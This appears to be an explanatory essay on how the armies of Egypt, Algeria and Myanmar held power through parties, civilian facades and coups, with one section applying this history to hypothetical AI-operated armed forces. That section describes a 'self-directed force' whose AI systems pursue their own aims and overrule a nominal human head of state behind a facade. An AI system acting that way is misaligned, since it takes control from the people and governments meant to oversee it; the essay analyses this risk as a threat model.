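# How Armies Stay in Power: Egypt, Myanmar and Algeria, and What They Suggest About AI-Operated Forces

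## Military rule, civilian facades and the three countries in outline

Military rule is government by officers of the armed forces, usually after a coup d'état, in which a small armed group seizes the state from within. It was common in Latin America, Africa and Asia from the 1950s to the 1980s and has become rarer since. In *Military Rule*, a review of the research, Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) counted 21 countries out of 150 that soldiers had ruled at some point between 2000 and 2010.

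Soldiers find it easier to take power than to keep it. Military regimes don't last as long as democracies or other kinds of dictatorship, as Geddes and her co-authors note, even though soldiers hold the weapons and spend their careers learning to obey orders. The danger comes mostly from inside the army, since any officer who commands a few hundred troops could in principle overthrow the leader, and other officers carry out most of the successful attempts. Officers also tend to care more about the army's unity than about holding office, so a military government that starts to split will often negotiate a return to the barracks.

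The armies of Egypt, Algeria and Myanmar (Burma until 1989) did not follow this course. Egypt's officers took power in 1952 and the other two armies a decade later, and in December 2026 all three are still the strongest political force in their countries. Egypt had an elected civilian president, Mohamed Morsi, for one year, and Myanmar had an elected government for five years under a constitution the generals had written. A coup ended each government.

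Part of the explanation is that an army can give up formal office and still hold power. Elischer, in *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies*, listed eleven countries where officers staged a coup after 1990 and then held multiparty elections managed to their advantage. Only Gambia's military had lost its political influence by the time he wrote. Fiji has since become a second case, as the leader of its 2006 coup lost office after the December 2022 election.

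### Terms

*Military domination* is a lasting arrangement in which the armed forces decide who may govern and on what terms, whether or not officers hold office. In 2019, for example, Algeria's generals pushed out Abdelaziz Bouteflika, a civilian who had been president for twenty years, during mass protests, and kept their own position. The political scientist Steven Cook called this pattern "ruling but not governing".

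A *junta* is a group of officers that governs openly after seizing power, such as the State Law and Order Restoration Council, which ruled Myanmar by decree from September 1988. Juntas differ in how much the other officers can constrain the leader. Under *collegial military rule*, senior officers can together constrain or replace the leader, as Brazil's did between 1964 and 1985, when they negotiated each presidential succession among themselves. Under *strongman rule*, one officer rules and his fellow officers cannot constrain him. The usual example is Idi Amin, who seized power in Uganda in 1971 and had many other officers murdered.

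Most military governments begin with officers sharing power, and some later become strongman rule. Geddes and colleagues describe this change as a bargain that turns out badly for the other officers. The first leader needs their support, so he shares money and influence with them in return for their promise not to overthrow him. In a disciplined army that promise is credible, because senior officers can guarantee their subordinates' behavior. In a divided army they cannot, so the leader has a strong reason to build a political party as a counterweight. If he plays the party and the army's factions off against each other well enough, he eventually no longer needs to consult anyone.

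*Civilianization* means turning military rule into formally civilian rule, through retired officers, elections, parties and constitutions, while the military keeps control. Min Aung Hlaing, the army chief who seized power in Myanmar in 2021, became president in April 2026 after an election that critics said was meant to entrench the military, according to the Associated Press report *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticises ASEAN peace plan* (2026). Despite his new title, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) refused to invite him to its November summit, and Myanmar Now still called him the junta chief in *Myanmar's Min Aung Hlaing remains barred from ASEAN summit despite assuming presidency* (2026).

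A *civilian facade* consists of civilian offices and elections that carry out or provide cover for decisions the army controls. *The Second Republic* (Sayigh, 2025), for example, describes an Egyptian parliament whose candidates and party lists are arranged by the security agencies and whose members then approve the president's decrees. *Reserved powers* are posts, budgets, seats or vetoes that law or custom keeps for the armed forces. Myanmar's 2008 constitution, for instance, sets aside a quarter of the seats in parliament for officers named by the commander-in-chief. A *military economy* is the set of companies, land, contracts and budgets that the armed forces control for their own benefit. Egypt's ranges from road building to fast-food outlets. Parties, facades and independent income are *survival techniques*, practices that help a ruling army keep power.

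*Withdrawal* is a military's handover of government to civilians it does not control. Argentina's junta withdrew in 1983, a year after it lost the Falklands War, and the elected government put its former leaders on trial.

On the day of the handover, withdrawal and civilianization can look the same, because in both cases there has been an election, a civilian takes the oath and the troops are in barracks. The difference shows when the new government does something the army will not accept. In *Why we must understand civilian participation in military rule*, Ben Hammou makes the related complaint that foreign governments routinely demand a "civilian" government after a coup, and officers routinely meet the demand by handing power to a party of their allies.

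### The three countries

In the table, "open" means that officers ruled in their own name, and "veiled" means that they ruled as civilians or through them.

| | Egypt | Algeria | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seizure of power | July 1952: the Free Officers, a secret group within the army, overthrow King Farouk | 1962: the army built up across the borders during the independence war installs Ahmed Ben Bella; in 1965 its commander, Houari Boumediene, overthrows him | March 1962: General Ne Win's coup, after an army caretaker government in 1958–60 |
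| Main ruling parties | Arab Socialist Union (1962–78); National Democratic Party (1978–2011); no official ruling party since, but several loyalist ones | National Liberation Front (the only legal party until 1989); Democratic National Rally (from 1997) | Burma Socialist Programme Party (1962–88); Union Solidarity and Development Party (from 2010) |
| Open military rule | 1952–56; 2011–12 | 1965–76; 1992–95 | 1962–74; 1988–2011; 2021–26 |
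| Veiled military rule | 1956–2011; since July 2013 | 1962–65; 1976–92; since 1995 | 1974–88; 2011–21, with an elected opposition party in government from 2016; since April 2026 |
| In power, December 2026 | President Abdel-Fattah al-Sisi, a former general, with the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, the body of top commanders | President Abdelmadjid Tebboune, a former civil servant, with General Saïd Chanegriha, the chief of staff | President Min Aung Hlaing, the former army chief |

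Some of these dates depend on judgement. Algeria's generals set up a council in 1992 with a civilian, Mohamed Boudiaf, as its chairman, so one could fairly call the whole period veiled. Egypt's year under Morsi, from June 2012 to July 2013, belongs in neither row.

### Are these military regimes?

Scholars disagree about whether the term fits, and the disagreement affects how surprising these armies' survival should seem.

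In its widest sense, military rule means any dictatorship whose leader is or was an officer, which includes Egypt from 1952 to 2011. Many researchers use a narrower sense, in which several senior officers must influence decisions and be able to restrain the leader. By that definition, Geddes and colleagues count Brazil as a military regime but not Egypt. The strongest sign they look for is an officer corps that can enforce term limits and manage the succession. Brazil's officers did this every few years, whereas in Egypt Nasser died in office, Sadat was assassinated, and Mubarak ruled for almost thirty years before he fell.

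The amount of military rule counted depends heavily on the definition. One widely used dataset classifies a dictatorship by its leader's biography, and generally counts a leader who ever served in the armed forces as military. It has 1,737 years of military rule across all countries between 1946 and 2008. The dataset that Geddes and her co-authors built on the narrower test has 575. Two studies of how military rule ends can therefore reach opposite results without either having made a mistake. The biographical rule is also awkward for Algeria, whose present government it would presumably classify as civilian because Tebboune rose through the bureaucracy.

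Algeria is hard to classify on any test. Its ruling party and its army both grew out of the war against France, and Ben Hammou cites it as a case where this shared origin blurs the difference between civilian and soldier. Belkacem Elguettaa, in Sayigh and Toronto's collection *Politics of Military Authoritarianism in North Africa* (2021), describes a three-way contest in which the presidency and the intelligence service could bargain with the generals and sometimes neutralise them. Bouteflika weakened the generals this way, with the intelligence chief's help. Elguettaa thought that after 2019 the generals had no serious competitor left. Elischer writes more cautiously that civilian politicians have reduced the army's influence, but that it remains a key decision-maker in choosing the president.

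Formally, Algeria's president outranks its army chief. Tebboune is commander-in-chief and defence minister, while Chanegriha is chief of staff and the minister's delegate. When Chanegriha installed a regional commander in October 2026, the state news agency, Algérie Presse Service, reported in *Army General Saïd Chanegriha installs 1st Military Region Commander* that he did so on Tebboune's behalf. These titles show who signs the orders, but in Algeria that has often been a poor guide to who makes the decisions.

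In Egypt the argument is about whether the president or the army is in charge. Risa Brooks, in the same collection as Elguettaa, wrote that Sisi keeps his position at the generals' behest. Yezid Sayigh argued in *The Second Republic* that the question is a distraction because the two sides' interests have fused, and he judged Sisi to be "in clear command". Eighteen months later he sounded less sure. On 17 October 2026 Sisi said that he would leave office in 2030 and that the military academy would train possible successors. In *Egypt’s Abdel-Fattah al-Sisi Has Pledged to Leave Office in 2030*, Sayigh (2026) reads this as an attempt to weaken the generals' hold on the succession, and writes that the army and the intelligence services "effectively hold him hostage". His main evidence is a report by the news site Mada Masr, whose unnamed sources said that neither had heard the plan before and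 that both held emergency meetings that evening. If the report is right, Sisi can surprise his generals, but it doesn't show whether he can overrule them.

Egyptian law is also unclear about who chooses the defence minister. *El Sisi appoints head of military academy as Egyptian defence minister* (The National, 2026) reports that the president has the exclusive right to pick the minister, although the constitution also gives the Supreme Council a say.

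For Myanmar, the dispute is over whether military rule was collegial or strongman rule. *Previous Military Rule and Democratic Survival*, a study of what happens to democracies that follow dictatorships, classifies the country's fifty-two years of military rule as collegial, like Brazil's. That is debatable, because Ne Win dominated for twenty-six of those years and another general, Than Shwe, for nearly twenty.

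These labels matter because collegial and strongman regimes differ in stability. *Regime and Leader Instability Under Two Forms of Military Rule* found that only collegial regimes are unusually fragile, chiefly because they are more likely to give way to democracy. If Myanmar's army ruled collegially, it is a striking exception. If Ne Win and Than Shwe were strongmen, its long hold on power is less surprising. The same reasoning applies to Egypt.

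The idea of military domination avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on who holds the presidency or how the generals treat one another. But an army that always gets its way seldom has to do anything visible, so the evidence for domination comes mainly from crises. That evidence supports grouping the three countries together. Egypt's army removed a president in 2011 and another in 2013, Algeria's forced one out in 2019, and Myanmar's overthrew an elected government in 2021.

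### Armed forces that AI systems operate

An *AI-operated force* is an armed force in which AI systems do most of the fighting, staff work and supply, with few humans in the chain of command. No such force exists. Armies use AI to find targets and steer drones, but people still hold the command posts and run the staff work and supply.

The history of military rule is relevant to AI-operated forces because armies have always needed people to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse. Serbian soldiers' unwillingness to shoot at protesters helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000. Geddes and colleagues say Egypt's army arguably dropped Mubarak in 2011 because it faced the same choice. They add that military rulers usually leave repression to special security agencies because they do not trust regular troops to do it. Many of the techniques rulers use to stay in power are ways of managing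 their dependence on soldiers, and a ruler whose weapons did not need willing soldiers might have no use for some of these techniques.

A *commander-controlled force* is an AI-operated force that reliably obeys one person or a small group. If it obeys one person, the nearest historical parallel is strongman rule, except that no fellow officers could turn their troops on the ruler. Land, companies and promotions have kept officers loyal in Egypt, and a commander of this kind would have far fewer officers to reward. He would still need revenue and a working economy, and he would probably want foreign recognition. He would also grow old, and someone would have to inherit control of the force.

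A *self-directed force* is an AI-operated force whose systems pursue aims that no human commander set. An army that acts on its own interests and overrules the president who nominally commands it is a closer comparison than a strongman. Facades matter more with such a force, because a human head of state could keep signing orders while having little to do with the decisions, and outsiders might be slow to notice. It is an open question whether the systems would act as one body or split into factions, as officers do.

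The comparison between ruling officers and an AI-operated force is an analogy, and it is only as good as the match between the features that matter. Both would command violence and need somebody to keep the country running. They would not share the wish for a pension, the family business that lives on state contracts, or the fear of prosecution. In Algeria that fear was real enough for Bouteflika to use his international standing to shield the generals. These motives explain much of what the three armies have done. In a commander-controlled force, the commander, at least, would still have them. A self-directed force might have none of them, so we can't assume that a technique that worked by satisfying officers' wishes would work on it.

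## 1952 to 1988: Officers take off the uniform and build ruling parties

In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), then the standard work on military politics, Samuel Finer argued that soldiers were unlikely to govern for long because armies have two "crippling weaknesses": officers know how to administer only a simple society, and they have no accepted right to govern.

Soldiers can keep order and run communications, and in a poor farming country that may be most of what a government does. An industrial country also needs people who understand finance, labor relations and public health, so officers have to persuade or force civilians to help them. The Allied armies that occupied Germany after 1945 had to bring in businessmen and other civilian specialists. Finer pointed out that even governments called military dictatorships included many civilians. In March 1961, for example, soldiers held 7 of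 16 cabinet posts in Iraq and 3 of 14 in Pakistan.

The right to govern matters even to rulers who have all the guns. A ruler whose only claim is that he is the strongest invites anyone who feels stronger to try to overthrow him, and Iraq had six coups between 1936 and 1941. Force is also an inefficient way to get obedience. Finer compared it to a schoolmaster who has to drag every pupil to class and so has hardly any time left to teach. He wrote that successful plotters who want to stay in power must "pretend to be something other than they are". They therefore look for a plebiscite, an election or a constitution that lets them treat the next plotters as rebels.

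Finer qualified this argument more than people usually remember. He thought an army's lack of a right to govern was no serious handicap where the public had little attachment to civilian institutions. He also admitted that he had very few cases. The open military regimes that had recently fallen were all in Latin America (Argentina, Peru, Colombia and Venezuela, between 1955 and 1958), while those in Asia and the Arab world were still in power. He forecast that the new states would alternate between military and civilian governments for a long time, since armies that intervene "can neither stay nor go".

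Other scholars were more hopeful about officers. The American political scientist Lucian Pye, who had studied Burma, argued that the army was often the most modern organization in a new state, because officers had to measure themselves against foreign armies and could see how far behind their country was. Battera (2021) notes in *Variations among North African Military Regimes* that Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser became a leading example of soldiers as state-builders. This view had some basis, as Geddes and colleagues cite Egypt after 1952 and Burma after 1962 as military-led dictatorships that redistributed wealth. But David Rees, reviewing Finer's book in The Spectator (*Poison Laurel*, 1963), objected to excusing a regime because it calls itself progressive. He wrote that doing so tells the people of new countries that they are incapable of government by consent.

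### Egypt

Finer thought Egypt the best example of an army that moved from influence behind the scenes to open rule and then into civilian dress. The Free Officers hadn't planned to govern. After their coup of 23 July 1952, they forced King Farouk to abdicate and installed a civilian prime minister, Ali Maher, who then refused to enact their land reform. On 7 September they arrested 43 politicians and replaced Maher with General Muhammad Naguib, the senior officer who fronted their movement. At the end of that month they attached thirty officers to each government department. In December they dismissed the politicians remaining in the cabinet and scrapped the 1923 constitution. Early in 1953 they banned all parties and gave supreme authority to their own leaders, as the Revolutionary Command Council, for a three-year transition. They also founded the Liberation Rally, the first of Egypt's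 official parties, to replace the banned ones.

The officers then split over whether to give up power. Naguib wanted elections and a return to the barracks. Nasser, the lieutenant colonel who had organized the conspiracy, wanted to stay. At the end of February 1954 Nasser's side tried to remove Naguib, but cavalry officers mutinied, crowds demonstrated for him, and he returned to office. For a month the council prepared for elections. Then transport workers, whose leaders were working with the Liberation Rally, went on strike against the return of the old parties, and Nasser's officers used the disruption to cancel the elections. Nasser became prime minister, and in November he put Naguib under house arrest. The Rally was never a strong party, but it had helped Nasser's side bring civilians onto the streets.

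When the transition ended in 1956, Nasser proposed a new constitution with a strong presidency and ran as the only candidate for president. In the June vote, the official results were 99.8 percent for the constitution and 99.9 percent for Nasser. He then dissolved the Revolutionary Command Council, and the officers in the cabinet gave up their ranks, except for the commander-in-chief, Abdel Hakim Amer. Finer called this "still military rule, albeit with fancy trappings". He accepted that Nasser was popular, but thought the army's support would keep the regime in power even if he were not.

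Nasser replaced the Liberation Rally with the National Union, which began organizing in 1957, and replaced that with the Arab Socialist Union in 1962. According to figures that Battera cites, officers made up 75 percent of the Arab Socialist Union's secretariat in 1962 and 43 percent in 1970. In 1964 they held 22 of the 26 provincial governorships.

Nasser's most ambitious party did not give him control of the army. For five years after he founded it, he still could not overrule his commander-in-chief, Amer, who ran the army almost as a private domain. Azmi Bishara's *The Army and Political Power in the Arab Context* describes an open conflict between the presidency and Amer that ended only when Israel defeated Egypt in June 1967 and Amer took the blame.

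When Nasser died in 1970, he was succeeded by Anwar Sadat, another Free Officer, who had a weak following in the ruling party, the Arab Socialist Union. In May 1971 the party's leaders and the ministers of war and the interior resigned together to bring Sadat down. The army's chief of staff and the commander of the Republican Guard sided with Sadat, who imprisoned his rivals. The party had millions of registered members but did nothing effective to save its leaders.

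Sadat broke the Arab Socialist Union into separate groupings and in 1978 founded the National Democratic Party, which most of the government's deputies promptly joined. Battera notes that the new party's rules barred serving officers from an active role. Officers also came to hold fewer civilian posts. Their share of ministries fell from between 41 and 66 percent at the end of the 1960s to about 13 percent by the end of Sadat's presidency in 1981, and in 1980 only five governors came from the army. Bishara adds that Sadat replaced the army's commanders more often than had been usual in Egypt, which made it harder for another commander to become as powerful as Amer.

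### Algeria

Algeria had a powerful army before it had a state. During the war against France, the best-equipped troops of the National Liberation Front (FLN) waited in Tunisia and Morocco, separated from Algeria by fortified lines the French had built along the borders, while the guerrillas inside the country took heavy losses. Colonel Houari Boumediene commanded this army of the frontiers. When Algeria became independent in July 1962, he backed Ahmed Ben Bella against the FLN's provisional government, and his troops fought their way past rival guerrilla units to Algiers. Ben Bella became president and made Boumediene his defence minister. Ben Bella then began to push out Boumediene's allies, and when he moved against the foreign minister, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, Boumediene had Ben Bella arrested on 19 June 1965.

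Boumediene governed without a constitution for eleven years, through a Council of the Revolution made up mostly of officers. Bishara describes the army as the foundation of his rule but says that it did not govern. Boumediene governed with a mix of soldiers and civilians and a loyal circle, the Oujda Group, named after the Moroccan border town where he had built up his following. According to Battera, soldiers held roughly a third of the posts in his governments of the 1960s.

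The FLN was the army's civilian arm. Boumediene did not need to create a party, because the FLN had led the revolt that began in 1954, was already the only legal party and had a prestige no new party could match. He headed it himself, and veterans of its wartime army ran it for him. It enrolled workers, peasants, women and young people in official associations and supplied the candidates for single-party elections. But it made few important decisions, and he let it decline for much of his rule.

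Finer thought that a military regime could become truly civilian, but he found only two examples, Mexico and Turkey. Both countries' armies, much like Algeria's, had come out of a revolutionary war. Mexico's generals founded a party in 1929 to settle disputes among themselves, and successive presidents brought in unions, peasants and civil servants until the army was one interest among several. A civilian became president in 1946. By this reasoning, Algeria was the most likely of the three countries to end up with a party that could control its soldiers.

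The succession to Boumediene, who died in December 1978, showed how far it was from that point. The two obvious candidates were Bouteflika and Mohamed Salah Yahiaoui, who ran the party. Senior officers wanted neither and chose one of their own, Colonel Chadli Bendjedid, commander of the Oran military region. Bishara writes that Bendjedid was the most senior in rank and age, and that only the army was able to impose a candidate. The FLN formally made the decision at a party congress in January 1979, which passed over Yahiaoui and nominated Bendjedid. Voters approved him the next month, with no opponent on the ballot.

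Bendjedid then found the party useful. He restored its standing as the ruling party and required the heads of the official associations to join it. By the end of 1981 both Bouteflika and Yahiaoui had lost their places in its leadership. Bendjedid also professionalized the army and gave it a general staff, which Boumediene had done without for years.

### Burma

Burma's army first governed in 1958, when the ruling party split and Prime Minister U Nu asked the army chief, General Ne Win, to form a caretaker government and organize elections. Officers cleaned up Rangoon, moved squatters out and brought some prices down. U Nu won the 1960 election, and Ne Win handed back power even though many officers had preferred U Nu's opponents. At that point, Burma seemed to support the views that officers were modernizers and that they would give up power.

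Two years later, on 2 March 1962, Ne Win took power for himself. His troops arrested U Nu and his ministers, and the army justified the coup as a way to stop the minority states from breaking away. A Revolutionary Council of officers replaced parliament. In July it founded the Burma Socialist Programme Party, and in 1964 it banned all other parties. A civilian, Chit Hlaing, wrote the party's doctrine on instructions from his military employers. Robert Taylor (2014), reviewing the historian Yoshihiro Nakanishi's *Strong Soldiers, Failed Revolution*, remarks that if Chit Hlaing's ideas had not been available, Ne Win would have had to get someone to invent something like them.

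For nine years the party was small and the officers governed through their council. In 1971 Ne Win gave the party a Central Executive Committee to take the main decisions, and in 1972 he retired from the army and made most of the committee's members do the same. He dropped the title of General and became U Ne Win, using the ordinary Burmese form of address. A referendum in December 1973 approved a constitution that allowed no other party, and in March 1974 the Revolutionary Council gave way to an elected assembly, which made Ne Win president.

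Historians disagree about how much of this Ne Win meant. The usual view was that he built the party to camouflage a military dictatorship. Nakanishi's *Party-State Manqué* argues that in the 1970s he tried, and failed, to create a real party-state, in which the party would control appointments to the top posts. The forced retirements of 1972 are good evidence that he tried, since he had little reason to take his closest colleagues out of the army if he only wanted camouflage. Many committee members who were also ministers gave up their ministries in 1973, which is also consistent with Nakanishi's argument.

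There is more agreement that the party failed. Taylor reports Nakanishi's finding that it never gained autonomy from its military founders, who had to find civilian jobs for officers as they retired. Jon Wiant, who studied the army of these years, noted that its political leaders changed into civilian clothes in 1972 but that the army remained the seat of power. Ne Win gave up the presidency to a retired general, San Yu, in 1981, but he stayed party chairman and continued to direct the government from that post.

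### How an officers' party works

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in the chapter *Dictatorial Survival Strategies in Challenging Conditions* in their book *How Dictatorships Work*, start from the danger that other officers pose to a ruler who took power in a coup. Fewer than twenty men have sometimes been enough for a successful coup. If a small group seizes the palace and the airport and nobody shoots back, most other officers go along, whatever they privately think. The ruler of a divided army therefore can't rely much on senior generals' promises of loyalty.

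An officer who has taken power can protect himself by promoting friends or creating a presidential guard, but other officers notice these steps at once and may launch the coup he was trying to prevent. A party looks less threatening. He announces it, often makes it the only legal one, and chairs it himself or appoints a close ally to do so. Then he recruits civilians with salaries, government jobs, school places and contracts. These people lose their advantages if he falls, and they command no troops.

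A ruler can put party recruits in the way of a coup, since officers dislike ordering troops to fire on fellow citizens. When two leading officers publicly attacked a treaty that General Alfredo Stroessner, the ruler of Paraguay, had decided to sign, his party brought about 50,000 people to the capital in more than 1,400 vehicles and gave them red T-shirts and a free lunch. The officers gave up their opposition. Party members can also report suspicious meetings and get people to the polls on election day. An election gives the ruler a claim to office that did not come from his fellow officers, so they have a weaker case for taking it back.

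Next, the ruler moves decisions out of the officers' council and into party bodies whose members he picks. The clearest example is Somalia, where General Siad Barre began in 1969 with a council of 25 officers whom he had to consult. In 1976 he transferred its powers to a party committee of 75, made up of officers and his civilian supporters, and real authority soon passed to a politburo of five that included his son-in-law. He could reward loyal officers with party seats and remove dangerous ones from command by giving them civilian titles. Similarly, the members of Ne Win's committee had to leave the army in 1972, and Bendjedid got rid of Bouteflika and Yahiaoui by taking away their party positions.

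A united army can refuse to let its leader build a party. When General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla, the military ruler of Colombia, proposed a party of his own in the 1950s, more than a hundred angry officers confronted him in a meeting that lasted hours, and the plan was dropped.

Geddes and her co-authors think rulers create parties in their own interest, at other officers' expense. Finer thought rulers wanted parties mainly to make themselves look legitimate, and that most such parties were mere offshoots of the army. Geddes and her co-authors cite Nasser's National Union as an example, following the political scientist Amos Perlmutter, who thought Nasser wanted to weaken the Revolutionary Command Council. The dates fit this explanation only loosely, since Nasser had dissolved the council before the party began organizing.

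### The evidence on parties founded after a coup

To test their theory, Geddes, Wright and Frantz used data on the world's dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. In about 40 percent of cases the group that seized power was already a party. Of the other groups, 38 percent later founded a party, 9 percent took over an existing one and 52 percent did neither.

If a ruler uses a party against his colleagues, he should control it. In three-quarters of the regimes that founded a party after the seizure, the dictator or a close relative led it, and in the rest a close ally did. Parties should also appear when the ruler needs to win an election. Regimes founded them in 31 percent of cases in the year of an election for the leader or the year before it, and in 4 percent at other times. Parties should also be more common where the army is badly divided. The researchers used the first dictator's rank as a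 sign of division, reasoning that junior officers can hold on to power only where the chain of command has already broken down. Among 135 first leaders who took power by force, two-thirds of the low-ranking officers founded a party, compared with just over a quarter of those of middle or high rank.

They also compared each military-led regime before and after it founded a party. Afterwards the dictators were less likely to consult other officers or give them the most important ministries. Founders of parties usually took other precautions as well. They personally controlled the internal security services in 72 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent where no party ever existed, and created new paramilitary forces in 52 percent, compared with 17 percent.

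The main result is how often each kind of regime collapsed. The last column of the table is the calculated average time a regime would last if its yearly risk of collapse never changed.

| Party behind the dictatorship | Chance of collapse in a given year | Average life at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 10 years |
| Founded after the seizure of power | 4.5% | 22 years |
| Founded earlier, to contest elections | 3.8% | 26 years |
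| Founded earlier, to lead an insurgency | 1.9% | 53 years |

The gap between the first two rows is the most informative, because regimes of both kinds usually began with a coup. The calculation allows for lasting differences between countries, but it can't show that the party itself keeps a ruler in office. A ruler who founds a party also tends to build a loyal guard and take over the secret police, and any of these might keep him in office. A regime also has to survive long enough to found a party, which may make parties look more protective than they are. The calculation also controls for the regime's age, which probably removes some of this bias.

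The findings on coups are less solid. Attempts succeeded 22 percent of the time where the regime had founded a party and 29 percent where it never had one. After five years in power, the figures were 20 and 35 percent. In the fuller statistical models, though, parties have no significant effect on successful coups, and their effect on all attempts is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. A separate comparison of 67 dictators also shows a lower coup risk after they founded a party than before, but the risk falls in the first years of most dictatorships anyway.

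New parties seem to prevent only coup attempts by insiders who want to replace the leader and keep the regime, with no clear drop in coups that remove the whole ruling group. In *Dictators beware!*, published in The Loop, Jun Koga Sudduth reports the same pattern from her work with Nam Kyu Kim on parties and other nominally democratic institutions, and calculates that more than 62 percent of coups between 1946 and 2010 changed the regime. Regimes with parties must therefore last longer largely for reasons other than coup prevention. Geddes, Wright and Frantz acknowledge this and look for the explanation in the party's hold over civilians.

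Egypt fits the theory best of the three countries. Nasser was a 34-year-old lieutenant colonel when he led the coup, he had to fight other officers for control, and his parties grew as the council disappeared. Yet a party explains only part of why the regime lasted so long. At a steady risk of 4.5 percent a year, a regime would have about a 7 percent chance of lasting the fifty-nine years from the 1952 coup to Mubarak's fall in 2011. At 10.1 percent a year, the chance would be about 0.2 percent.

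Burma fits less well. Ne Win was the army's commander, about fifty years old, and his chain of command mostly obeyed him. Only a minority of such rulers establish parties. Algeria belongs in the table's last row because the FLN existed before the state did. Later research has emphasized such revolutionary origins.

The theory also implies that armies will lose influence as parties grow. Officers did leave Egypt's cabinet and governorships in the 1970s, and Sadat and Ne Win both had more freedom from their generals than a junta's chairman would. But when ruling-party leaders and senior officers disagreed, as in Egypt in 1971 and Algeria in 1979, the officers got their way. Neither country's ruling party had armed men of its own to send against the army. Burma's party had none either, and when mass protests broke its hold on power in 1988, the army took over the government within weeks.

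## 1988 to 1999: Revolts, lost elections and a return to open military rule

At the start of 1988 Algeria and Burma each had one legal party, led by officers or former officers. Four years later both parties had lost power and the generals were in charge. In between, each country held a competitive parliamentary election, Burma's first in thirty years and Algeria's first since independence, and each army refused to accept the winner.

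### The uprisings of 1988

Burma had once been the richest country in Southeast Asia. By 1988 the United Nations classed it as one of the world's least developed countries, and its government had almost no foreign currency left, according to the US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1988*. In March, 41 student protesters suffocated in an overcrowded police van. After more riots in June, Ne Win resigned as party chairman, and the party replaced him with Sein Lwin, whom many Burmese held responsible for the earlier killings.

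On 8 August students, monks and civil servants went on strike across the country, and soldiers fired on them. Two days later troops shot doctors and nurses outside Rangoon General Hospital. The State Department thought more than 2,000 people had probably died in six days. Sein Lwin resigned after 17 days in office.

The party then chose a civilian leader, Maung Maung, who offered multiparty elections. Troops left the streets, the police disappeared from the cities, and committees of monks, students and local elders kept order. On 26 August about a million people gathered at Rangoon's Shwedagon Pagoda, according to Human Rights Watch (2013). The speakers included Aung San Suu Kyi, whose father had led Burma to independence.

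The opposition's leaders turned Maung Maung down because they did not trust the government that had appointed the election commission, and they wanted an interim government first. Derek Tonkin, a retired British diplomat, suggests in *The 1990 Elections in Myanmar (Burma)* that the army might never have stepped in if they had accepted. The general who led the coup later said much the same, though he had an interest in blaming them. On 18 September the army took over as the State Law and Order Restoration Council (SLORC), under General Saw Maung, and over the next few days soldiers killed perhaps 1,000 people in Rangoon. The junta kept the same election commission, which the opposition now accepted.

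Algeria's crisis came a few weeks later and was much shorter. Most observers had thought the country one of the most stable in the Third World, according to MERIP's *The Resilience of Algerian Populism* (1992). But the price of oil had collapsed, and in October young people rioted in Algiers and other cities. Soldiers put down the riots, and several hundred young people died, according to The Nation's *Western Front*. MERIP's article attributes the riots partly to popular rejection of one-party rule and partly to a power struggle inside the regime.

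President Chadli Bendjedid responded by opening up the political system. A new constitution, approved in February 1989, ended the FLN's monopoly, and the following month senior officers gave up their seats on the party's central committee. The army had therefore distanced itself from the FLN before Algerians could vote for another party.

### Two elections the armies lost

In 1989 the junta renamed Burma Myanmar and put Aung San Suu Kyi under house arrest. It still held the election in May 1990, and her party, the National League for Democracy (NLD), won four-fifths of the seats. The old ruling party, now called the National Unity Party, won no seats in Rangoon, even in districts with army barracks.

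In Algeria the winner was the Islamic Salvation Front (FIS), which called for an Islamic state. It had already taken 55 percent of municipal posts in the local elections of June 1990, according to EBSCO's *Algeria Holds Its First Free Multiparty Elections*. The government introduced two-round voting for the parliamentary election. According to International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature*, it expected that few seats would be settled in the first round and that other parties would then combine with the FLN against the Islamists. In May 1991 the FIS called a mass strike over how the government had drawn the districts. The government declared a state of siege, postponed the vote and jailed the party's two main leaders, but the FIS still ran in the election.

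| | Burma/Myanmar, May 1990 | Algeria, first round, December 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats decided | 485 | 231 of 430 |
| Turnout | 73% | 59% |
| Winner | NLD: 392 seats, 59.9% of the vote | FIS: 188 seats, 47.5% of the vote |
| Former ruling party | National Unity Party: 10 seats, 21.2% | FLN: 15 seats, 23.5% |

The voting rules exaggerated both defeats. A strictly proportional count would have given each of the former ruling parties between a fifth and a quarter of the seats, enough to bargain with. Algeria's planners misjudged the rules twice. According to Country Studies' *Algeria Democratization, October 1988 January 11, 1992*, they had also expected the quite different rules of 1990 to help the FLN.

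The FIS needed only 28 more seats for a majority and was ahead in about 140 of the 199 districts still to vote. Human Rights Watch's *Prelude to the Cancellation of Elections* (1992), which puts the party's first-round total at 189 seats, found no evidence of large-scale fraud. Bendjedid resisted pressure to stop the election and said he was ready to work with an Islamist parliament. On 11 January 1992 the generals forced him to resign. The next day the High Security Council, an advisory body that officers dominated, cancelled the second round.

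Two days later, the same body created a five-man High State Council to exercise the president's powers. Only one member, the defence minister Khaled Nezzar, was a general. The regime brought back Mohamed Boudiaf, a hero of the independence war who had been in exile since the 1960s, to chair the council. An analysis written soon afterwards for the Western European Union's Institute for Security Studies called the episode a "legalised military coup d'état".

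The council's defenders argued that they had saved democracy from a party that would have abolished it. Ali Haroun, the human rights minister and a council member, told French television that the FIS had promised to hold no more elections once it took power. Its leaders had given people real reason to fear this. Nobody can test the claim now, but a government that wanted to protect future elections could have started by keeping the president, who had promised to stay in office alongside the new parliament.

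### Did Myanmar's junta break its promise?

Four days after the 1988 coup, the junta's intelligence chief, Khin Nyunt, told foreign military attachés that the army would hand power to whichever party won the election. It never did. In July 1990 the junta declared that it alone could make laws and that the elected representatives' job was to draft a constitution.

Tonkin argues that the junta's failure to transfer power straight after the 1990 election was no surprise. In June 1989 its spokesmen told a press conference that elected representatives would have to write a constitution first. The NLD protested about these terms, and Aung San Suu Kyi complained in an interview that July that the process might take months or years.

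In The Irrawaddy's *The 1990 Election* (2015), the Swedish journalist Bertil Lintner calls this a rewriting of history and argues that the rules changed because the wrong party won. He quotes Saw Maung telling officers in January 1990 that forming a government after the election was not the army's job. Two weeks before the vote, Saw Maung also said a new constitution was "not our concern".

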